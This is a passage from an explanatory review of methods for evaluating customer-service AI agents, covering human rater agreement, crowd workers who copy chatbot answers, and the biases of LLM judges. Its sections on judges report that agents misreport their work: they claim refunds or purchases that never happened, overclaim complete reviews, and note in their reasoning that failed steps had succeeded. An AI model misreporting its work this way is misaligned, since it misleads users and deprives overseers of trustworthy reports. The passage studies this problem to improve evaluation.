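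The guideline tells raters how to handle difficult cases, such as a mistake that the agent later corrects. It can also require them to explain their ratings. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of human preferences about conversations with text and images, structured written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points.

A guideline can also raise agreement by changing the question. If the airline asked only whether the agent had looked up the booking before cancelling it, almost any two raters would agree, because they could check the log. But an agent can look up a booking and still cancel it improperly. Im's annotators made a similar but milder change when they agreed to overlook corrected mistakes.

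A practice round shows where the guideline fails. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested a set of labels for chatbot behaviour on students and revised it after each round. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters and for scales as well as categories:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

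Alpha rose from 0.18 in the first round, with 11 raters, to 0.49 in the second, with five. The conversations also changed between rounds, so the revisions may not account for all of the increase.

In the main study, every rater practised on three conversations written by the researchers. After each one, the software showed where the rater's answers differed from the researchers' and why. The third conversation was a test, and raters who made more than one or two mistakes, depending on the task, could not continue. This removes careless raters, but it also removes people who sincerely read a label differently. The researchers then measure agreement only among the remaining raters, whom they selected for reading the labels as they do.

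The raters then label the real conversations separately. They should not see one another's answers, the LLM judge's verdict or which version of the agent they are reading, since any of these could increase agreement without making the labels more accurate. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that crowd workers' ratings depended heavily on the day, so they collected ratings for all the chatbots they wanted to compare at the same time.

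Researchers should measure agreement on these first, independent labels, and report the counts as well as the statistic. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they remember about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0. One rejection is too few to tell whether the two would recognise the same bad items.

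Researchers settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by asking a more senior person. This produces a usable label but can hide how much the raters disagreed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers sorted survey answers by theme. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and after discussion it was 100%. The second figure means only that they settled every disagreement, possibly because one researcher deferred to the more confident or senior one.

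Majority votes also hide disagreement, because three raters answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, even if they are all guessing. *FACE* (2025), which scores conversations with search and recommendation systems, collected 20,962 annotations from 109 crowd workers. Three workers per question were enough to settle 92% of the questions, and the researchers recruited more for the rest, but average alpha was only 0.436.

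The airline should keep each rater's original label alongside the final one. Failing a conversation is a more forgivable error for a judge when one of the three raters also failed it than when all three passed it. Without the original labels, nobody can find the disputed conversations or calculate agreement in another way.

### Scales, pairwise choices and specific behaviours

Raters can score a conversation, choose the better of two, or mark each turn where the agent did a specific thing. Smith and colleagues compared several ways of collecting scores and choices. They made three comparisons among four Facebook chatbots, and in each they expected one particular chatbot to be better. The table shows how often that chatbot won when raters chose which one they would prefer to talk to.

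| Difference between the chatbots | Choose a reply at each turn | Choose between whole conversations | Judge each turn of one chatbot | Score one whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger or smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| With or without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every respect. Side-by-side comparison made differences in length obvious, and raters in the middle of a conversation were quickest to notice nonsensical replies. Scores for whole conversations varied most when the researchers repeated the analysis on batches collected at different times. These scores also seemed to depend more on the last few turns than on the first few, which in customer service could favour an agent that mishandles a booking but ends the conversation politely.

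Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a better method, but this assumes that the favoured chatbot really is better. A method that wrongly rewards long replies would also have done well in the first row.

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch and colleagues argued for having raters mark specific behaviours. Trained raters assessed 400 conversations with four chatbots, using scores from 1 to 5, pairwise choices and yes-or-no labels for 16 behaviours, such as whether a reply contradicted an earlier one. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the scores or choices. The labels were also often better for telling chatbots apart. There was a statistically significant difference in five of the six pairs of chatbots when raters marked self-contradictions, compared with two pairs when they scored conversations for consistency and one when they chose the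 more consistent conversation.

Raters can agree about things that don't matter, so Finch and colleagues also tested whether these labels predicted the quality scores given by the people who had held the conversations. Labels for contradictions, irrelevant replies and lack of empathy predicted the scores, but labels for the use of facts mostly did not, even though raters can check facts.

More recent studies suggest that for raters to agree on a behaviour, it must be visible as well as specific. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), five people annotated real and simulated meetings and debates. When they scored whole conversations from 1 to 10, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.52 for consistency and 0.44 for collaboration. When they marked ten behaviours turn by turn,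 the correlation between their counts ranged from 0.73 for interruptions to 0.001 for misunderstandings.

Annotators can see an interruption in the transcript, but to mark a misunderstanding they have to infer what one speaker thought another had meant. The rarity of misunderstandings also contributed to the lower agreement, since the average annotator found fewer than five in 1,080 turns. The correlations compare totals for each conversation, so two annotators who marked different turns could still seem to agree.

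Asking raters to choose between two responses does not guarantee that they will agree. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, the same three people answered a yes-or-no question and chose between responses. Kappa for pairs of raters was between 0.38 and 0.51 on the yes-or-no question but between −0.02 and 0.23 on the choices. The two tasks also asked about different things, so the format may not explain the lower agreement on the choices.

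For an airline, this suggests asking raters whether the agent obtained a "yes" before cancelling, and in which turn, rather than asking them to score policy compliance from 1 to 5. Such questions do not help much with the insurance clause, which requires judgement.

### Three raters and 242 voice conversations

A study of voice agents shows that averages can hide variation. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared three trained raters with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations, 120 for a shop and 122 for a telecom company. The agent knew nothing about the customer in one set of conversations, had a description of the customer in another, and inferred a description during the conversation in the third. All three authors work at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software and so has a commercial interest in automatic evaluation.

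The raters read each conversation alongside an example of how it should have gone and scored it on twelve measures. A fourth, senior annotator handled the conversations on which they disagreed most. Two of the measures hardly varied, and the table covers eight of the other ten. Spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of the three raters' averages, divided by their mean. The scores come from the first rater, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in that order.

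| Measure | Spread among raters | Telecom scores | Shop scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important details correct, such as order numbers | 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.44 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.14 | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Customer's effort (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.45 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after a "yes" | 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.51 / 0.43 |
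| Confirmation requested when required | 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Clarifying questions that were necessary | 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.78 / 0.38 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 0.46 | 1.67 / 0.42 / 0.93 | 2.51 / 1.88 / 2.02 |
| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.77 | 0.05 / 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.46 |

The raters' averages agreed most closely for items such as order numbers. They agreed least on how often the agent reached the goal after a speech-recognition error, and second least on how many turns it needed to recover from an error. In one telecom set, the raters' averages for recovery were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns, probably because they differed on when an error begins and when the agent has corrected it.

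The first rater and the judges differed most on the two safety measures, where the three raters' averages were fairly close to one another. For irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, the first rater's score was 4.0 to 6.1 times the judges' in the telecom sets and 1.2 to 1.8 times in the shop sets. Choosing another rater would not remove the telecom gap, because the lowest score any of the three gave there was 0.79.

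By Singh and colleagues' own definitions, the judges were stricter on safety than people were, although the paper concludes the opposite. The score is the share of irreversible actions that the agent took only after the customer explicitly agreed, so a high score means a safe agent. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), the earlier Sprinklr study that introduced the measure, also treats 1 as ideal. The first rater found that the telecom agent had nearly always obtained agreement, while the judges found that it usually had not.

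If the raters are right, a company that relied on these judges would get many false alarms about safety, rather than a false sense of security. That would also cast doubt on Purwar and Choudhary's finding that agents are weak on safety, because it rests on low scores from the same two judge models. If the judges are right, three trained people missed most of the unconfirmed actions. Someone would have to reread the conversations to find out who is right.

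The judges were stricter than the first rater on some things, but they gave the agent more credit for reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error.

Singh and colleagues also report correlations of 0.975 and 0.903 between the first rater's scores and those of the other two. These correlations compare average scores over whole sets of conversations, so they do not show whether the raters agreed on individual conversations. Two raters who each found a fault in 10 of 40 conversations would have identical averages even if they had picked none of the same conversations. The correlations also span different measures, so they are high partly because all the raters scored turn efficiency high and customer effort low.

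One measure also inflates the correlations between the first rater and the judges. In the shop domain, the correlations over ten measures are 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. They drop to about 0.70 and 0.76 without recovery turns, which has values around 2 while the other measures lie between 0 and 1.

The human data also has some oddities. The third rater's shop scores are identical to three decimal places in all three sets, on all twelve measures, which is hard to explain unless someone reused one set of scores. Some raters' averages exceed 1 on measures that are supposed to be shares. Labels for individual conversations would help explain these problems.

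### What more raters can cure

Two raters may disagree because one of them was careless. For example, a rater who has been reading conversations for hours might miss the line that gives the ticket class and approve an improper cancellation. Such mistakes are more or less random, so a majority vote among more raters will usually correct them.

Raters may also disagree because the rule is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of qualified raters read it one way and 40% the other. The majority of a 25-person panel will choose the more popular reading about 85% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel will do so more often. If the airline that wrote the rule intended the other reading, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The airline has to rewrite the rule or say what it means.

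Raters may also disagree because they differ in values or experience. One rater may find an agent's apology warm and another may find it grovelling, without either being mistaken. Adding raters gives a better estimate of how many people react each way, but it does not reveal a correct answer, and a majority label leaves out the minority's reactions. In *AttuneBench*, the pair of raters who agreed least on preferences also differed most in age, sex and mental health. With only three raters, this may well be a coincidence.

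Asking raters to label the same conversations again a month later helps distinguish these causes. A careless rater will contradict some of the earlier labels, whereas someone who reads the rule differently will mostly repeat them. Raters also differ in how strict they are. For *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether 421 simulated user messages sounded natural. One called 11.9% of them natural and another called all of them natural, and kappa was 0.057. The researchers note that few disagreements involved the extreme labels, so many annotators probably perceived the messages similarly but disagreed about what counts as natural. Adding raters at random would average over these standards without showing which one to use.

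For random errors, there is a formula for how many raters are enough. Charles Spearman and William Brown, two psychologists, published it independently in 1910. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A common, though arbitrary, target for reliability is 0.8. If a single rater's reliability is 0.69, close to the kappa on Im's task question, reaching that target takes 0.8 × 0.31 / (0.69 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8 raters, so two are enough. The policy kappa of 0.306 gives 0.8 × 0.694 / (0.306 × 0.2) ≈ 9.07, so ten are needed. Satisfaction, where two people comparing the same pair of conversations had a kappa of 0.189, requires 18 raters.

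These numbers are approximate because they use kappa in place of r. In the formula, r is the correlation between two interchangeable raters whose errors are independent. For yes-or-no labels, kappa equals that correlation only when both raters pass the same share of conversations. If one rater is more lenient, kappa is lower than the correlation. The formula also applies to the average of the raters' labels, such as "seven of ten passed it", not to a majority verdict.

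The assumption that raters' errors are independent is the more doubtful one. If all the raters misread a clause in the same way, the formula counts their shared mistake as reliability.

The number of raters needed also depends on which conversations they read. In the earlier example, the same 84% agreement gave a kappa of 0.11 when most conversations passed and 0.68 when half did. The formula gives 32 raters for the first case and two for the second. An airline whose agent rarely fails would need an impractically large panel to label a random sample reliably. It may do better to have a few experts closely review conversations where failures are more likely.

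### Raters who use language models

All this assumes that human raters do the rating themselves. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, can instead paste a conversation into a chatbot and copy its answer.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a language model. This is not an estimate of how many answers are affected, because researchers who had met the problem may have been more willing to respond, and others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

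In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin looked for this behaviour directly by running a five-minute survey about drones and recording what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants from Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, of using a language model, and 84% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected nobody, but a drop from four people to none could be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

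Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a different danger, surveys that software completes with no person involved. Researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders cannot inspect. The low figures do not contradict Xu and Malkin's, since the study was looking for software acting alone, not for people who paste in a chatbot's answers. The figures may not stay low, since the lead author, who works at Prolific, said things were changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead.

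Most of this evidence concerns written answers, where the style or a long pasted passage can reveal a chatbot's use. There is almost no such trace when a rater just clicks "pass" or "fail". Xu and Malkin do not know whether their suspects also used a chatbot for the multiple-choice questions. Only 67% of the suspects passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. All three chatbots that the researchers tried answered it correctly, so many suspects were probably clicking without reading.

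Copied verdicts are more dangerous than careless clicking because they can raise agreement, whereas careless clicking lowers it and researchers may notice. If several raters consult the same model, their labels will match, and the formula above will count this as reliability. If that model is also similar to the LLM judge under test, the judge's apparent agreement with people will really be agreement with a similar model.

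Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for multiple-choice labels. The researchers first have a language model label each conversation, then group the conversations by the model's label. Within each group, they measure how often two raters give the same conversation the same label, and subtract how often one rater's label for a conversation matches the other rater's label for a different conversation.

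Suppose the model passes 100 conversations, and two careful raters both fail the same 20 of them. The raters agree on every conversation, while their labels for two different conversations picked at random match about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A rater who copies the model passes all 100 and matches a careful rater 80% of the time, whether the conversations are the same or different, so the copier scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

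The check did well on two real sets of labels to which the researchers had added simulated cheats. It has not been tested in the same way on real cheats, who may use a different model or copy only the hard cases. An honest rater who happens to agree with the model on everything also scores 0, so a low score is a reason to look at a rater's work before throwing their labels away, for instance by giving them a few conversations with known answers that the model gets wrong.

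## How an LLM judge reads a conversation and where it errs

An LLM judge usually has to decide from a single prompt, whereas a human rater can ask what a rule means or come back to a conversation the next day.

### From the record to a verdict

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt of a judge that checks τ-bench shop conversations one step at a time. In its example, a customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from a recent order. The agent has found the account by name and postcode and now calls a tool to look up an order. The judge has to decide whether this look-up is a mistake.

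The prompt gives the model the role of a quality analyst and describes four kinds of error: giving the user wrong information, reasoning badly, misusing a tool, and leaving out a necessary question or look-up. The model is instructed to report any error, even an inefficient step. The prompt then gives the list of tools, the shop's policy, the conversation so far with its tool results, and the step to be judged. The judge writes out its reasoning, then a short criticism, and finally the kind of error or "none".

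Pisupati and colleagues show the judge nothing that happened after the look-up, so it can't tell whether the order turned out to be the right one. They also withhold its own verdicts on earlier steps. They do this to mimic a judge that checks an agent during the conversation.

Many judges get only part of the record because long records take a lot of compute to process. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges of web agents saw at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges of phone agents up to 48 small screenshots, spaced evenly over the run. Showing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Using 192 even smaller screenshots with the same total number of pixels also lowered accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

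A judge can notice an error but fail to score it properly if the rubric, which lists what the judge should score, has no category for it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for agents that handle purchases. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 rounds. The rubric had no category for skipped confirmations or a wrong shopping cart, so 113 of 114 such notes ended up under "brand voice". None of the 125 notes made the agent fail its release check.

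Developers often call a judge several times and take a majority vote. This helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from call to call. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), taking three votes from one judge on refund conversations with planted faults tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 cases of the fault type that was hardest for the judge to detect, and in 32 of those, all three calls had missed the fault.

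Evaluators who combine votes from different judge designs can at least adjust how strict the result is by changing the number of votes a pass requires. Wang and colleagues combined six designs that all used GPT-5-mini. When a pass required three votes, 90.0% of the passes were correct, and the panel passed 93.3% of the runs that had succeeded. Requiring five votes raised the share of correct passes to 95.1% but lowered the share of successful runs that passed to 67.4%.

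A judge's verdicts can also change when its model and prompt stay the same. Mohammadi reran the same judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and 111 of 400 verdicts changed, although both runs used settings meant to remove randomness.

### Whole conversations, single turns and pairs

A judge that reads the whole conversation can tell whether a mistake affected the outcome. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini read complete runs by a phone agent and matched human verdicts on 89% of 128 runs (kappa 0.77). Judging each screenshot separately made the judge more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

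Turn-by-turn judging is more useful for errors that the agent later covers up or corrects. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent recommends a restaurant although its database search found nothing. The agent recovers later, so the dialogue still gets 100% on the usual automatic metrics. In TD-Eval, an LLM judge instead rates every reply from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the database and adherence to policy.

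Ten graduate-level annotators rated conversations on the same three criteria. For whole dialogues, TD-Eval's agreement with people, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the traditional scores. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.56. But in the round that measured agreement among annotators, nearly 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5, so the study provides little evidence about whether the judge and the annotators would identify the same bad replies.

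TD-Eval also has the judge read two agents' conversations about the same task and pick the better one or call them equal. It converts the results into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. This is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of an agent, but it can't show that either is good enough, because one can win even if both cancelled a booking against the airline's policy.

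All these judges depend on a record of what happened. A judge with its own tools could check whether the agent's claims were true, for example by looking up the booking after the conversation to see whether the cancellation went through. It would still have to work out whether the airline's policy allowed the change. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the environment this way, on search, data and desktop tasks.

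### Agreement about chat

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped make LLM judges popular. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions. In one, the chatbots had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with "A". GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

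The often-repeated figure of over 80% agreement between LLM judges and people comes from chat comparisons, and it doesn't carry over to agents that use tools. In a chat comparison, the judge sees both answers and only has to pick the one people prefer. To tell whether an agent really made a refund, the judge needs to know what is in the database, because a polite reply looks much the same either way. The chat comparisons also included many easy pairs. Agreement was about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. A judge of a single agent conversation has nothing to compare it with.

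In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at grading answers to questions with a right answer. In 14 of 20 trials with maths questions, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Asking it to work out the answer before grading cut these errors to 6, and giving it its own independent solution as a reference cut them to 3.

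### Believing the agent

Agents mislead their judges in much the same way, by describing what they have done. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories for *AgentRewardBench*, from web agents doing tasks such as shopping and filling in IT forms. Six experts labelled each for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. The researchers then tested 12 LLM judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed had in fact failed.

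In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then noted in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this as fact. The judge's prompt contained both the agent's reasoning and the evidence, and the reasoning was much easier to follow.

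An agent's account of its own work is unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files.

Laksh Advani measured the problem for customer service in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from eight models. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 were what Advani calls false successes. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund was on its way when the database had no record of it. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the customer can check the phone.

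Advani tested the judges on a much smaller sample of 295 conversations. Each judge classified the task as completed or not completed and gave its confidence in that classification. Advani converted these answers into a failure score, which ranges from low for a confident "completed" to high for a confident "not completed". The AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier, measures how well these scores separate false successes from real ones.

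No prompt came close to making any of the five judges reliable. None scored above 0.65, and guessing would be expected to score 0.5. The best result was 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same model scored 0.576 when it read the whole conversation and 0.632 when given the benchmark's full task specification. With only about 100 conversations of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

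The agent's wording seems to be a large part of the reason. On a failure scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored conversations in which the agent claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those in which it admitted failure. In a small further test, Advani took closing messages in which the agent admitted failure and rewrote them to sound confident. This flipped roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts, even though the agents' actions stayed the same.

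The limit of 0.65 applies to the failures most likely to fool a judge, rather than to failures in general, because Advani found the false successes by searching for phrases such as "successfully". The main judge in *GAUGE* reached an AUC of 0.73 on a wider mix of conversations.

Advani's result on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it looks. The best judge scored 0.54, but all the agents in that test had failed. The test compared those that claimed success with those that admitted failure, so a perfect judge would have marked them all as failures with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

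The second result compares a simple word-frequency classifier with LLM judges. Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of conversations the classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. These figures are not directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations but nearly half of the judge's. At the judge's proportion, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of conversations could catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, and the classifier's is still higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.64 for the judge. But the classifier needs labelled examples from the same business, since its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop ones, or the reverse.

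Checking only for error messages from the tools misses failures that an LLM judge can find by reading the conversation. For example, a tool that cancels the wrong order still returns a success status. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that status signals alone revealed 31% of 29 failed τ-bench shop runs, fewer than any version that used a language model.

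### Faults that never reach the reply

Some companies show the judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. To test this practice, Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk where a fixed script handles every request correctly. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, makes the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. Mohammadi then planted one fault at a time, such as a refund without the eligibility check. This gave 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones that needed no human labels.

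In 175 of the faulty runs, the refund or handover was still correct. A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model, flagged 45% of these after reading only the request and reply. This sounds as if it found nearly half the faults. But it also flagged 33% of the clean runs, and many of the faulty runs ended with exactly the same reply as the clean run they came from. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

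paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the faults that left the outcome correct, this is 0.048, or about 5 percentage points. Most of the 45% came from the judge's tendency to flag certain kinds of case whether or not they contained a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds that had no faults.

The same model did far better when it saw the whole record and was told to check each step. It flagged 77% of the 175 runs and none of the 100 clean ones. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, across both kinds of outcome. The instruction mattered as well as the record. In a later experiment, paired discrimination for those 200 faults was 1.00 when the judge was told to check every step, but 0.69 when it saw every step and was told to assess only the reply.

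This judge still missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had added to otherwise correct replies. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the record contained no subscription. The judge checked the six steps, found no problems and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It always caught an invented apology voucher, but it caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. A company that wants to know whether replies are true should probably ask for that check separately.

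Planted faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. When Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the desk itself for 60 conversations, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of these 13 and 4 of the other 47, while the judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. There are too few cases to say which judge was better, but the step-by-step judge's perfect record on planted faults that left the reply unchanged clearly did not extend to real ones.

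### Right place, wrong reason

A judge may fail a conversation for a bad reason, which matters if developers use its comments to fix the agent. For *Counsel*, three data scientists checked every criticism the judges made of 185 τ-bench shop conversations and 40 coding tasks. The three agreed well on a first batch of 15 trajectories (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). The table covers the shop conversations.

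| Judge | Steps flagged | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that the best judge was right about where an error occurred roughly 88% of the time and about the reasoning roughly 65% of the time. Pooling their counts for shop and coding tasks gives slightly lower figures of 87% and 60% for Qwen3. More reasoning clearly helped GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the unjustified flags may also have arisen because the annotators knew how each conversation continued and the judges did not.

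The annotators looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so these percentages don't account for errors that every judge missed. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly flagged 314 shop steps as containing an error, and Qwen3 correctly flagged 182. If the annotators were consistent, Qwen3 missed at least 132 errors, even though it has the best percentages in the table.

### Lenient and strict judges

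False passes can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the sets of web tasks that Lù and colleagues used, the experts found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of tasks and one built on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge reversed the order, scoring them at 50.0% and 52.6%. The benchmark's own program also reversed it, at 25.6% and 29.5%, because it was too strict. For instance, when a user asked for a national park, the program rejected a full sentence containing the right name because it accepted only the name itself.

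But not every LLM judge is lenient. Wang and colleagues tested six judge designs with five models on 931 phone-agent runs, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. They then examined runs that at least four of five existing designs had misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, 71 of 78 such errors were false passes, often because the judge overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a half-finished task. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were false fails, most often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier.

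Other studies have also found strict judges. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge look for invented or unsupported content in 225 runs by industrial agents. The judge reported some in 79.1% of runs, compared with 68.3% for human reviewers, and kappa was 0.456. In Mohammadi's study, an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run, so the detection rate alone would give a misleading picture of its accuracy.

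### Position, length and family

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the result. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 23.8%, and for 75.0% it chose whichever answer came first. The researchers suspected the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but tested neither explanation. Their remedy was to ask twice with the order swapped and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

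Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the same bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Yet Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so asking such a judge again with the answers in the same order just repeats the bias.

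LLM judges seem to favor long answers less than they did. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). They did not test padded answers, though, so a judge that did well in their study could still prefer them.

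Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to determine whether the models favoured themselves. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant preference. In the phone-agent study, the Qwen judge was harsher on failed runs by a Qwen agent, with a false-pass rate 8.8 points lower than expected, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear effect. *GAUGE*, however, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more generous to Claude agents than GPT-5.5 was. The effect probably varies with the model and the task, so using a judge from another family is an easy precaution but does not guarantee unbiased judgements.

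### Newer judges

Judges have improved most where answers are plainly right or wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of such questions, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the chat questions from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, at 0.451 and 0.457. People often disagree about the chat questions, which limits how well any judge can do. A judge's rank on one set is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th on the chat questions but 20th on JudgeBench.

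For agents, the progress is less clear. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, from November 2026, retested judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench trajectories. The judges that write out their answers had a precision of 77% to 89%, whereas no judge had reached 70% in 2025. But they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, compared with 83% for the GPT-4o judge of 2025. They all had lower F1 scores than Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability and scored 75.0%. The GPT-4o judge had scored 75.9% on the larger set. The newer judges look stricter but not clearly better, though the samples and prompts differ.

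The LLM judges were good at detecting when an agent was stuck in a loop (F1 of 84% to 90%) but poor at detecting unwanted side effects (27% to 34%), though only 19 runs had any. For a customer-service agent, a forbidden cancellation is one such side effect. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about half of the forbidden writes when it judged without the policy.

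## What would show that an LLM judge can replace human raters

LLM judges miss many failed agent conversations, yet four benchmarks from 2026 report that their judges agree well with people. The benchmarks' developers cite this agreement as a reason to let the judge score everything else.

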